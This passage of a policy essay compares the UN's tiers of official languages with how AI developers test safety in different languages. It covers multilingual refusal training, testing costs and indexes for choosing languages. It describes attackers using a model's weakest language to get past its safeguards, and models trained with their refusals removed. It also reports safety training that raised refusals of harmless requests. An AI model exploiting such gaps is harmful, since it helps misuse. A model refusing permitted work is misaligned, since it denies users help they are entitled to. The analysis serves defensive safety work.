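| Is there a right to request the missing service? | Yes, for delegations and representatives | No general right |
| Is there a way to change the tier? | Yes, a vote of member states | The developer can change it, or a law or contract can force it to |

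The UN column covers only the Assembly's rules, and some of today's inequality between languages at the UN would fail the first test. For example, no rule puts French below English in the Secretariat, yet Secretariat hiring strongly favours English. This practice is closer to the situation in AI than the rules of 1946 are.

### Rules and habits

Anthropic deliberately chose the seven languages in its standard safety tests and published some of its reasons, but the choice isn't binding, and the company could drop Hindi from the next model's tests. No one may ever have decided whether to test a language like Somali. A developer working down a list of widely used languages has to stop somewhere, and the rest go untested.

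The Frontier Model Forum has suggested something closer to a rule for tests on weapons and cyberattacks. High-priority languages would get full treatment, a second tier would get basic treatment, and low-resource languages would have a safety minimum. Somali would probably be in the bottom tier, but its speakers would at least have a written minimum, as Russian speakers did in 1946. But the industry would write that minimum for itself, and the Forum doesn't propose giving speakers a vote.

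### Who can see the gap

A gap in UN interpretation is easier to notice than a gap in AI safety testing. A delegate without interpretation knows it as soon as he puts on his earphones, whereas a Swahili speaker gets a fluent answer from an AI model and has no way to tell that nobody tested the safeguards behind it. There are exceptions in both cases.

A poor translation at the UN, like a weak AI safeguard, can be hard to detect for the person relying on it. If an interpreter leaves out a "not", a delegate listening to the Russian channel hears a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. The delegate is still more likely to find out than an AI user is, because other people in the room heard the original and the next speaker's reply may make no sense. A late translation is easy to notice, but under simultaneous issuance, where all language versions are released together, people outside the Secretariat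 may not know which language caused the delay.

People outside the meeting room can miss out on a UN service without knowing it. A builder in Lima who never sees an English-only call for bids doesn't know she has missed a chance to bid, because she would notice the missing Spanish version only if she knew the English one existed.

Some AI failures are obvious to users. Any Somali speaker would have noticed that the small open models' replies were incoherent. But incoherent replies show that a model's Somali is poor, which is a different fault from weak safeguards.

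The two faults tend to occur together, as they did in the AfriGuard test, so fluency is some evidence of protection. But it isn't reliable, since Mistral answered a harmful request in coherent Swahili.

Users can't easily measure the gap themselves. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 1 per cent of self-harm prompts in English and 5 per cent in Swahili. Someone who sends ten such prompts in Swahili has a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no unsafe answer, and a person in crisis may not recognise one if it appears. A researcher would need about 280 prompts in each language for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test.

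A developer has these numbers for the languages it tests, so the only reason users can't see the gap in those languages is that the developer doesn't publish it. For weapons and cyberattack risks, the Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results by language, and by dialect or script where relevant, instead of as a single overall score. The recommendation doesn't cover ordinary harmful requests. For those, Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, pools seven languages into one score in its recent system cards.

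Publishing how safe a model is in each language carries a risk that the UN never faced. Nobody could do harm by knowing that Russian was a second-tier language in 1947, but attackers could use a list of a model's weakest languages to decide where to start. They can also find those languages by trying a few, so secrecy probably does more to keep users uninformed than to stop attackers. One compromise would be to publish each language's results on self-harm and medical advice, and share those on weapons only with governments.

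### Asking for a test in Somali

When a Soviet delegation asked for a Russian text, the Secretariat had to supply it. An equivalent rule for AI safety in Somali would need someone entitled to ask for an evaluation, someone required to respond, and a definition of what counts as a response.

The Somali government could ask a developer to test a model in Somali, and so could individual users or a hospital that wants to use a chatbot with Somali patients. The developer couldn't run a new test for each of them, but one good test of a model serves every Somali speaker who uses it. That makes a test easier to share than interpretation, which the UN has to provide again at every meeting.

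Nobody needs the developer's permission to test an open model, and one person tested four of them in Somali. Commercial models are harder to test because a researcher who sends them harmful prompts may break the company's terms of use. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls for companies to protect good-faith researchers from legal threats. Some companies already offer special access, but they choose who gets it.

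A modest version of the duty might require a developer to state within 30 days whether it has tested a model in Somali and, if so, what it found. A stronger version would require it to run the test, and a still stronger one would require it to fix any faults it finds. Each version should have a deadline, which the UN's rule on requested translations lacked.

People who request a test in their language should also have a say in its questions. Bhatia and colleagues point out that tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West, so a health test translated from English may leave out what Indian patients want to know about it. A developer could therefore respond to a request by translating an existing test and still not address the need behind the request.

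### The New Delhi commitments

The closest thing to a general promise on languages is the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a pair of voluntary pledges by AI companies. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced them at a summit in the country on 19 February 2026. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

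That list may be incomplete. It has eleven names, but the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) shows that the minister called twelve leaders to the stage. The list doesn't include xAI or DeepSeek, whose models were less safe in English than in nine other languages in the Stanford study.

Under the first commitment, companies will publish anonymised figures on how people use AI. The figures are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and are meant to inform policy on jobs and skills. If companies broke them down by language, anyone could also see where people use a model in languages that its developer doesn't test.

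Under the second commitment, signatories are to "evaluate multilingual capabilities on a subset of languages and cultural contexts", as quoted in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*. They are also to "collaborate with local ecosystems" on evaluations for under-represented languages.

This wording requires very little. It refers to capabilities, so a developer that tested its model's general knowledge in 42 languages but its safety only in English could plausibly claim to have kept the first part of the promise. It doesn't specify how large the subset must be or who chooses it. Companies also remain free to choose their tools and methods, according to a news agency report in the Lokmat Times.

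The commitments can also be read as including safety. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a voluntary reporting scheme that grew out of the G7's work on AI, and The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress there. The form lists multilingual evaluation among nearly twenty boxes a company can tick to show how it looks for risks and misuse, with a space for details. Bhatia and colleagues had warned that the commitments could become a "box-checking exercise".

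In July 2026, Anthropic said that its evaluations increasingly use native speakers to write prompts, instead of translating them, and to judge the answers. It also said that it works with new AI safety institutes and local researchers on under-represented languages. These practices would address some of the main weaknesses of translated tests, but Anthropic's account doesn't name the languages or give scores, so a Somali speaker can't tell whether Somali is included.

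Reactions to the pledges were mixed. Computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, regretted that the official outcome left out child safety and other dangers discussed at the summit. Bhatia and colleagues want independent evaluations, regular publication of detailed results, and reports back to the communities that helped with the tests. Those additions would help meet the test of notice, but they wouldn't give anyone a right to request a language.

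### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply, and its safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to list the large-scale risks their models could pose. In doing so, they must consider relevant information from initiatives that the EU's AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. That network ran the joint test in ten languages, so a poor result in Kiswahili could end up in a company's risk assessment.

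The code also says that managing these risks will often require measures that at least match the state of the art. If testing in many languages became normal practice, a company that tested only in English might find it harder to argue that it had done enough.

The code does little for a Somali speaker in Mogadishu, because its stated aim is to protect against harmful effects in the EU. A Somali speaker in Stockholm has a better claim to that protection. Signatories also send their full safety frameworks to the AI Office rather than to users.

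Separately, companies have to publish a summary of the data they trained a model on, and the official template includes the data's linguistic characteristics, according to the law firm Shoosmiths. Such a summary might show that a model was trained on Somali text, but not whether anyone had tested its safeguards in Somali.

The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. With those powers, the Commission could ask a developer about Somali and expect an answer, which a Somali speaker can't do.

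The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is available in all 24 official EU languages, but the code of practice is officially available only in English. Readers of other languages can use AI translations in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

### National tests and the Global Dialogue

Governments can organise tests without waiting for a developer to offer one. Besides leading the joint test, Singapore has held a contest in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to get models to produce stereotypes in regional languages. They succeeded more than 1,000 times, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and exposed culture-specific blind spots.

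Somalia didn't take part in the joint test, but Kenya did, and it has many Somali speakers, so it could propose Somali for a later round. But Kenya's staff didn't choose the models or the measures last time, and a government that finds a fault can't necessarily make the developer fix it.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all member states, was due in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Days earlier, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Schlaepfer, 2026) suggested that the meeting discuss requiring developers to document which languages their products cover, and that it press for checks on particular languages in safety tests before release. Christian Schlaepfer is a former Swiss diplomat who negotiated AI policy at the UN.

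Schlaepfer also proposed using what governments already control. A government could make investment in its languages a condition of public contracts. Archives and public broadcasters could let developers use their recordings and texts only in return for better performance and safety in those languages.

A small country has limited power to bargain in this way. Somalia is a minor customer for the leading AI companies, and developers may already have copied much of the Somali text online. Schlaepfer proposes that countries form coalitions, which would suit Somali because it is also spoken in Djibouti, Ethiopia and Kenya.

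A broadcaster that traded its archive only for better Somali in a model could make the model's harmful answers more usable, so it would also need to insist on safety tests.

A binding international right to request tests looks unlikely for now. White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised oversight of AI at the New Delhi summit, and many leading developers are American. Contracts and data agreements are more realistic because they don't need the US government's consent.

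### Changing a tier

AI developers can change their tiers much faster than the UN changed its own. The UN took from 1946 to 1973 to make Chinese a working language of the Assembly, while Anthropic added five languages to its standard safety tests with a single system card.

AI developers can also undo a change as quickly as they make it. Anthropic stopped giving separate scores for each language in part of its cards within months of publishing them, without needing anyone's agreement. By contrast, no language has lost its working status in the UN General Assembly.

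One benefit of the UN's slowness was that opponents of a change had to explain themselves. The Chinese delegate in 1949 could challenge the cost of Chinese line by line because he had the Secretariat's estimate. A Somali speaker who asks why a developer doesn't test Somali may be told that it would cost too much, but will rarely get a figure to dispute.

### Is the UN a fair standard?

The UN is an awkward model of fairness. Its language rights belonged to states and their delegates, and speakers had no say unless a government chose to represent them. In 1968 the government in Taiwan cast China's vote, though it ruled only a small fraction of the world's Chinese speakers. Most languages have never had any status at the UN. AI companies, by contrast, offer at least some service in Yoruba and Somali, and no state had to demand it.

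In the UN's defence, people could contest its tiers in public. The Soviet Union lost the vote on Russian in 1949, but it knew what it had lost and which governments it had to persuade, and Russian won in 1968. Someone who wants better AI safeguards in Swahili has no such vote, and may not know that safeguards differ between languages.

This defence is strong for languages with government backing but much weaker for Romani, whose speakers are a minority in every country where they live. If AI developers copied the UN's procedure exactly, Romani speakers would have to wait for a government to take up their cause. They would gain more if charities, hospitals and researchers, as well as states, had a right to request tests.

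## The cost of full protection in more languages, and how to choose them

If hospitals, charities and researchers could all request safety tests, a developer might be asked to test a hundred languages in the same month. It would have to decide which to test thoroughly, which to test lightly and which to leave for later. The UN made a similar decision in 1946, and the AI industry's clearest current proposal for choosing languages looks a lot like the UN's approach.

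### The Forum's tiers and the UN's

On 7 July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum suggested three tiers of languages for tests on weapons and cyberattacks, since nobody can test more than 7,000 languages in depth. The UN's arrangement of 1946 compares with it like this:

| Tier | UN, 1946 | Frontier Model Forum, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | English and French: full service without asking | High-priority languages: full evaluation |
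| Middle | Chinese, Russian and Spanish: some automatic service, much of the rest on request | Additional languages: basic evaluation |
| Bottom | All others: delegates may speak them if they bring an interpreter | Low-resource languages: a minimum safety floor and some research funding |
| Exception | None | More languages in tests of deliberate attacks |

The top tiers are much the same in both systems. In the middle tier, a Soviet delegation at the UN could ask for the documents it lacked, but the Forum doesn't suggest that anyone could ask for the missing safety tests.

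The Forum offers more to the least-protected languages than the UN did. The UN had no obligation to provide anything in Swahili, although it later chose to. According to UN News' *Top UN official stresses need for Internet multilingualism to bridge digital divide* (2009), UN Radio broadcast every day in Swahili and Portuguese as well as the six official languages. A guaranteed minimum would be worth more than these voluntary broadcasts, but the Forum doesn't specify what that minimum would contain. The UN's rules were similarly vague, since they never defined an "important" document.

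The two systems also choose their top languages differently. At the UN, a language needed votes. The Forum would consider the number of speakers, the presence of people likely to misuse a model, the variety of scripts and language families, and the resources available. The resource criterion favours languages that are already well served. The misuse criterion could put a small language in the top tier because a few of its speakers are dangerous, and its other speakers would benefit incidentally.

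### What an extra language costs

Few organisations employ as many translators and other language staff as the United Nations. Each language needs its own staff, and they have to start again with every new report. For documents, the cost is roughly:

yearly cost = words issued × cost per word × (number of languages − 1)

Translating a report into Spanish barely reduces the work of translating it into Russian, so a seventh official language would add about a fifth to the translation bill. Interpretation costs would grow faster because they depend on the number of language pairs.

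Exact costs are hard to find even in the European Union, which lets citizens write to the European Commission in any official EU language and get a reply in the same language. Ginsburgh and Moreno-Ternero (2020) note that only a few official documents break down costs by language.

AI training can be cheaper per language because a model applies much of what it learns about refusal in one language to others. If training in four languages also protects speakers of six others, the developer covers those six at almost no extra cost. Several recent experiments have tested how much refusal training carries over between languages.

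### Training in a few languages

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a model as its own teacher. For example, the teacher copy received a harmful request in Bengali, the English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The student copy received only the Bengali request. Training then moved the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's.

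Some tokens matter more than others, since a word like "cannot" can decide whether an answer is a refusal. Before a final rescaling, each token's weight in training was:

*w* = *c* × (1 − *p*)

Here *c* is the teacher's certainty, from 0 to 1, and *p* is the probability the student gives the teacher's preferred token. If *c* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.1, the weight is 0.81. If the student instead already gives that token a probability of 0.95, the weight is only 0.045.

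The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, but Llama 3 8B's failure rate also fell in Swahili, from 69.5 to 4.1 per cent. Qwen3 8B's failure rate in Swahili fell only from 94.9 to 63.8 per cent at best. Most of its remaining failures were invalid answers, and only 6.7 per cent of all its answers were unsafe, so safety training evidently can't make up for a model's poor Swahili.

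Qin and colleagues estimate that rival methods need between $450 and $1,200 worth of AI-generated training answers, while theirs needs none. Their estimate doesn't count computing time or translated requests, which their method still requires. But even $1,200 is trivial for a leading developer, so the price of such data is a poor excuse for leaving a language out.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, started with just 100 English requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and machine-translated them into six languages. They measured how strongly a model preferred the safe answer:

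reward gap = average log-probability per token of the safe answer − the same average for the unsafe answer

For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili, so the model had almost no preference in Swahili. Training the model to bring the gap in each language closer to the English one cut failures from 37.8 to 10.8 per cent in Swahili and from 52.4 to 4.8 per cent in Korean. Both languages were in the training data, so these results show that adding a language can take few resources, but not that the benefit spreads to languages left out of the data.

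In October 2026, Neuwinger and colleagues ran into the problem that AI models often refuse to translate harmful requests, even for safety training. They removed the dangerous words before translation, so "How do I make [a named explosive]?" became "How do I make [blank]?", which a model will translate. They then filled the blank with harmful terms, harmless ones or local references.

From 2,000 English requests, they produced training data in 44 languages. The trained models improved nearly as much in languages that were not in the training data as in those that were. The table gives average results for this and the other methods, including RefusEU, a dataset in 12 European languages from Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*:

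| Method | Model | Languages trained | Languages tested | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | Llama 3 8B | 4 | 10 | 21.2% | 2.0% |
| Reward gap | Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 6 | 31.9% | 6.0% |
| Templates | Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | up to 60 | 15.9% | 2.0% |
| RefusEU | Llama 3.1 70B, with refusals removed | 12 | 12 | 67.9% | 0.5% |

The rows aren't comparable because the tests differ and the first two also count invalid answers as failures. All the models are small or old by late-2026 standards.

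The template training had side effects. Llama's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 84.0 to 68.5 per cent, perhaps partly because of the quality of the general training data in the mix. Olmo 3 7B refused 19.8 per cent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 2.7 per cent. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since human reviewers agreed that a request was harmless only 65 per cent of the time. But self-distillation barely changed Llama 3's scores on general knowledge and mathematics, so a loss of ability isn't inevitable.

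#### Small and large models

Krasnodębska and colleagues started with Llama models whose refusals someone had already removed, and retrained them on different mixes of languages. Their results show that a model's size affects how well the training works:

| Languages trained | 8B model, high-resource | 8B model, low-resource | 70B model, high-resource | 70B model, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
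| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| All 12 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

These are the shares of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. The low-resource group consists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which have far more digital text than Somali or Twi. After training in all 12 languages, the small model still gave harmful answers in this group several times as often as the large one.

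Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough. The large model's results support this. It answered 19.8 per cent of harmful requests in Slovenian after English-only training and 1.5 per cent after training in all 12 languages, though the full mix also had 12 times as many examples, which may account for some of the improvement. But in the low-resource group, the small model was safer after training in English alone.

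But English-only training also made the small model much more likely to reply in the wrong language. The share of replies in the user's own language fell by nearly 40 per cent in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English still stops a Slovenian criminal from getting help, but it does much less for someone in a crisis who can't read English.

The choice of training language matters too. After training only in Spanish, the small model gave harmful answers to 1.9 per cent of requests in Portuguese. After training only in Latvian, it did so for 35 per cent of requests in English. A developer that can train in only a few languages should therefore check which ones most reduce harmful answers in the others.

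### Why testing stays expensive

A developer can't tell whether protection has spread to a language without testing it, because results in one language may not hold in another. The large model trained only in English gave harmful answers to 0.2 per cent of requests in Spanish and 19.8 per cent in Slovenian.

Testing also takes a lot of human work. As calculated earlier, it takes about 280 prompts per language to have a good chance of telling a 5 per cent failure rate from a 1 per cent one. If two people each spend five minutes on every answer, reviewing one language on one subject takes 47 hours. Reviewing a single model in 60 languages on the 16 subjects in Anthropic's standard tests would take about 45,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work.

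AI graders can do much of this, but the Frontier Model Forum recommends checking them separately in each language before relying on them. In the joint government test, a grader that did well in Kiswahili missed about half of the unacceptable answers in Japanese.

A leading AI company could pay for 20 years of work. Finding the right people is harder, especially for tests on weapons. Someone who judges whether an answer in Somali would help a person make a biological weapon has to know both Somali and biology. The test questions are themselves dangerous, and every extra translator or translation service could leak them. Export controls may also limit who can see them.

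After building a test, developers may have to replace its questions, because the old ones can end up in the training data of later models, sometimes in translation, and make those models look safer than they are. The Frontier Model Forum also wants developers to test the model and the finished product separately, so that they can tell whether a failure comes from the model or from its filters.

Developers can save money by sharing tests. AILuminate, a set of safety tests from the industry group MLCommons, covers English, French and Chinese, with Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese planned. A shared Tamil test costs much less than a separate one for each developer, but a widely shared test is also more likely to end up in training data.

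### Translating requests into English first

A developer could translate every request into English and run the English filter on the translation instead of building a separate filter for each language. The filter might then block the request or pass it to the model in the original language. The developer could screen the model's answer the same way.

This resembles service on request at the UN, because the developer pays for a translation only when someone writes in Swahili. But the user doesn't ask for the translation or see it. It goes to the filter, where it can help make the user safer.

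Translation makes most sense for languages that few people use. Suppose, with invented figures, that translation adds a hundredth of a cent to the cost of each request and that a Swahili filter costs $50,000 a year to build and check. Translation is then cheaper below 500 million requests a year. But it slows every answer slightly, and it may send private messages to another company if the developer doesn't run its own translation system.

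Its errors matter more than its price. In the invented example used earlier, a filter caught 95 per cent of attacks in English and 70 per cent in Swahili. If 90 per cent of harmful Swahili requests still look harmful after translation, the English filter catches:

0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 per cent

So translation beats the Swahili filter here, and would do so as long as at least about 74 per cent of the harmful requests kept their harmful meaning in translation. This assumes that the filter applied to the translations misses all the rest.

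Translation can also make a harmless request look harmful, so that the sender gets an unnecessary refusal. Slang, mixed languages and Arabic in Latin letters are likely to cause both this error and the reverse, where a harmful request looks harmless. An AI model used as the translator may refuse to translate a harmful request. The developer could treat that refusal as a warning, but over-cautious translators would then block harmless messages.

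Self-distillation may provide some of the benefit without translating each user's message as it arrives. During training, the teacher model receives the English version of each prompt, and the student model learns to answer as if it had received it too. The developer pays for the translations once instead of with every request.

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested translation on ordinary requests, not as a way to screen for harm. They translated the requests into English and the answers back, then had another model judge the language of the answers. For the 8B models, this gave better results in low-resource languages than answering directly, but it did little for the 70B models. The results suggest that translation helps most when a model is weak in the user's language.

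### How many people a list leaves out

Economists have a simple way to compare lists of languages. Ginsburgh and Weber (2005), in *Language Disenfranchisement in the European Union*, considered what would happen if the EU reduced its working languages and some citizens could no longer use their own for official purposes. The **disenfranchisement rate** is the share of people who speak none of the chosen languages:

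*D* = 1 − (*R* ÷ *N*)

*N* is the whole population and *R* is the number of people who speak at least one of the languages. Survey data from 2005 onwards showed that 63 per cent of EU citizens didn't speak or understand English, according to SMU, the Texas university where Weber worked. Ginsburgh and Weber therefore argued for keeping French and German as well.

The same calculation works for the UN's six official languages and for the seven in the safety tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Fable 5.1. The language catalogue Ethnologue gives these figures for 2026, including people who speak the language as a second one:

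| Language | Speakers (millions) | UN's six | Anthropic's seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,493 | Yes | Yes |
| Mandarin Chinese | 1,183 | Yes | Yes |
| Hindi | 611 | No | Yes |
| Spanish | 561 | Yes | No |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 335 | Yes | Yes |
| French | 334 | Yes | Yes |
| Russian | 210 | Yes | Yes |
| Korean | 82 | No | Yes |
| Total, with overlaps | | 4,116 | 4,248 |

The totals are too high because someone who speaks both French and English is counted twice. The UN's list therefore leaves out more than 50 per cent of a world population of about 8.3 billion, and Anthropic's leaves out more than 49 per cent.

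Counting only native speakers, so that each person is counted once, gives an upper limit. Modern Standard Arabic has no native speakers, because people grow up with a local form of Arabic and learn the standard one at school. The count therefore includes all 335 million of its speakers, few of whom are likely to be native speakers of the other languages. The totals are 2,390 million people for the UN's list and 2,332 million for Anthropic's, or rates of 71 and 72 per cent.

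So each list leaves out between half and nearly three-quarters of the world's people. *Official languages of the United Nations*, an encyclopedia article, puts the number of people who speak at least one of the UN's six at 2.8 billion. That would leave out 66 per cent of people today, though the estimate may be several years old.

Which list is better depends on how many speakers of Spanish, Hindi and Korean know none of the five languages the lists share, which these figures don't show. About 270 million people in India speak English, for example, and many of them also speak Hindi.

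The rate is more useful for choosing the next language. In *Ever Closer Union or Babylonian Discord*, Fidrmuc, Ginsburgh and Weber worked out which set of languages of any given size would leave out the fewest EU citizens. By this measure Spanish is the clear next choice, because adding it to Anthropic's seven languages would lower the rate by up to 6.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for Bengali, 1.1 for Swahili and about 0.2 for Somali.

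#### Close languages and bilingual users

The simple rate treats a Spanish speaker as completely left out, even though tests in French give some evidence about Spanish. Ginsburgh, Ortuno-Ortin and Weber, in *Disenfranchisement in Linguistically Diverse Societies*, developed a second index that takes the closeness of languages into account. One way to write such an index is:

*D*′ = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ *d*ᵢ

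Here *d*ᵢ is the distance from person *i*'s language to the nearest one on the list, from 0 for the same language to 1 for an unrelated one. If the distance from Spanish to French were 0.3, 100 million people who spoke only Spanish would add as much to the index as 30 million whose languages were unrelated to any on the list.

For AI, the distance between languages should reflect how well protection carries over from one to another, which isn't the same as how similar their words are. In the RefusEU experiments, the small model trained only in French gave harmful answers to 13.4 per cent of requests in Italian, a close relative of French, but only 1.4 per cent in Slovenian.

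Both indexes also assume that people will use a language on the list if they can. That was reasonable at the UN, where delegates knew which languages were available. But a student in Nairobi who knows English and Swahili counts as covered by Anthropic's tests even if she writes to Claude in Swahili. More people could therefore be writing in untested languages than the rate implies.

With those corrections, the measure suits user protection quite well. A person in a crisis depends on the languages they know, and each language a developer adds helps the people who use it. The measure still needs a minimum for small languages, because a developer trying only to lower the rate would take a very long time to reach Somali.

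### Why the rate fails for misuse

An attacker doesn't have to speak the language he writes in, so a language's number of speakers is a poor measure of the danger of leaving it less protected. Suppose a developer protected every language perfectly except Swahili, where 30 per cent of harmful requests still got an unsafe answer. At most 1.1 per cent of the world's people would lack full protection in their language, but anyone with a translation program could send harmful requests in Swahili.

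Adding Spanish to the tests, by contrast, could cover hundreds of millions more people without making that attack any harder.

The weakest-link model applies to misuse, so a developer needs to know the worst result in any language the AI model can write, counting only unsafe answers that someone could use. The developer could run a cheap automated test in every language the model handles, then pay experts to examine the languages with the worst results. But automated graders may be least reliable in the languages where the developer most needs them, so experts should also examine some languages that look safe.

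The two kinds of protection can therefore lead to opposite priorities. Somali would rank low by the number of people left out, but it could rank near the top for attack tests once a model writes good Somali, if the model's safeguards in that language haven't kept up.
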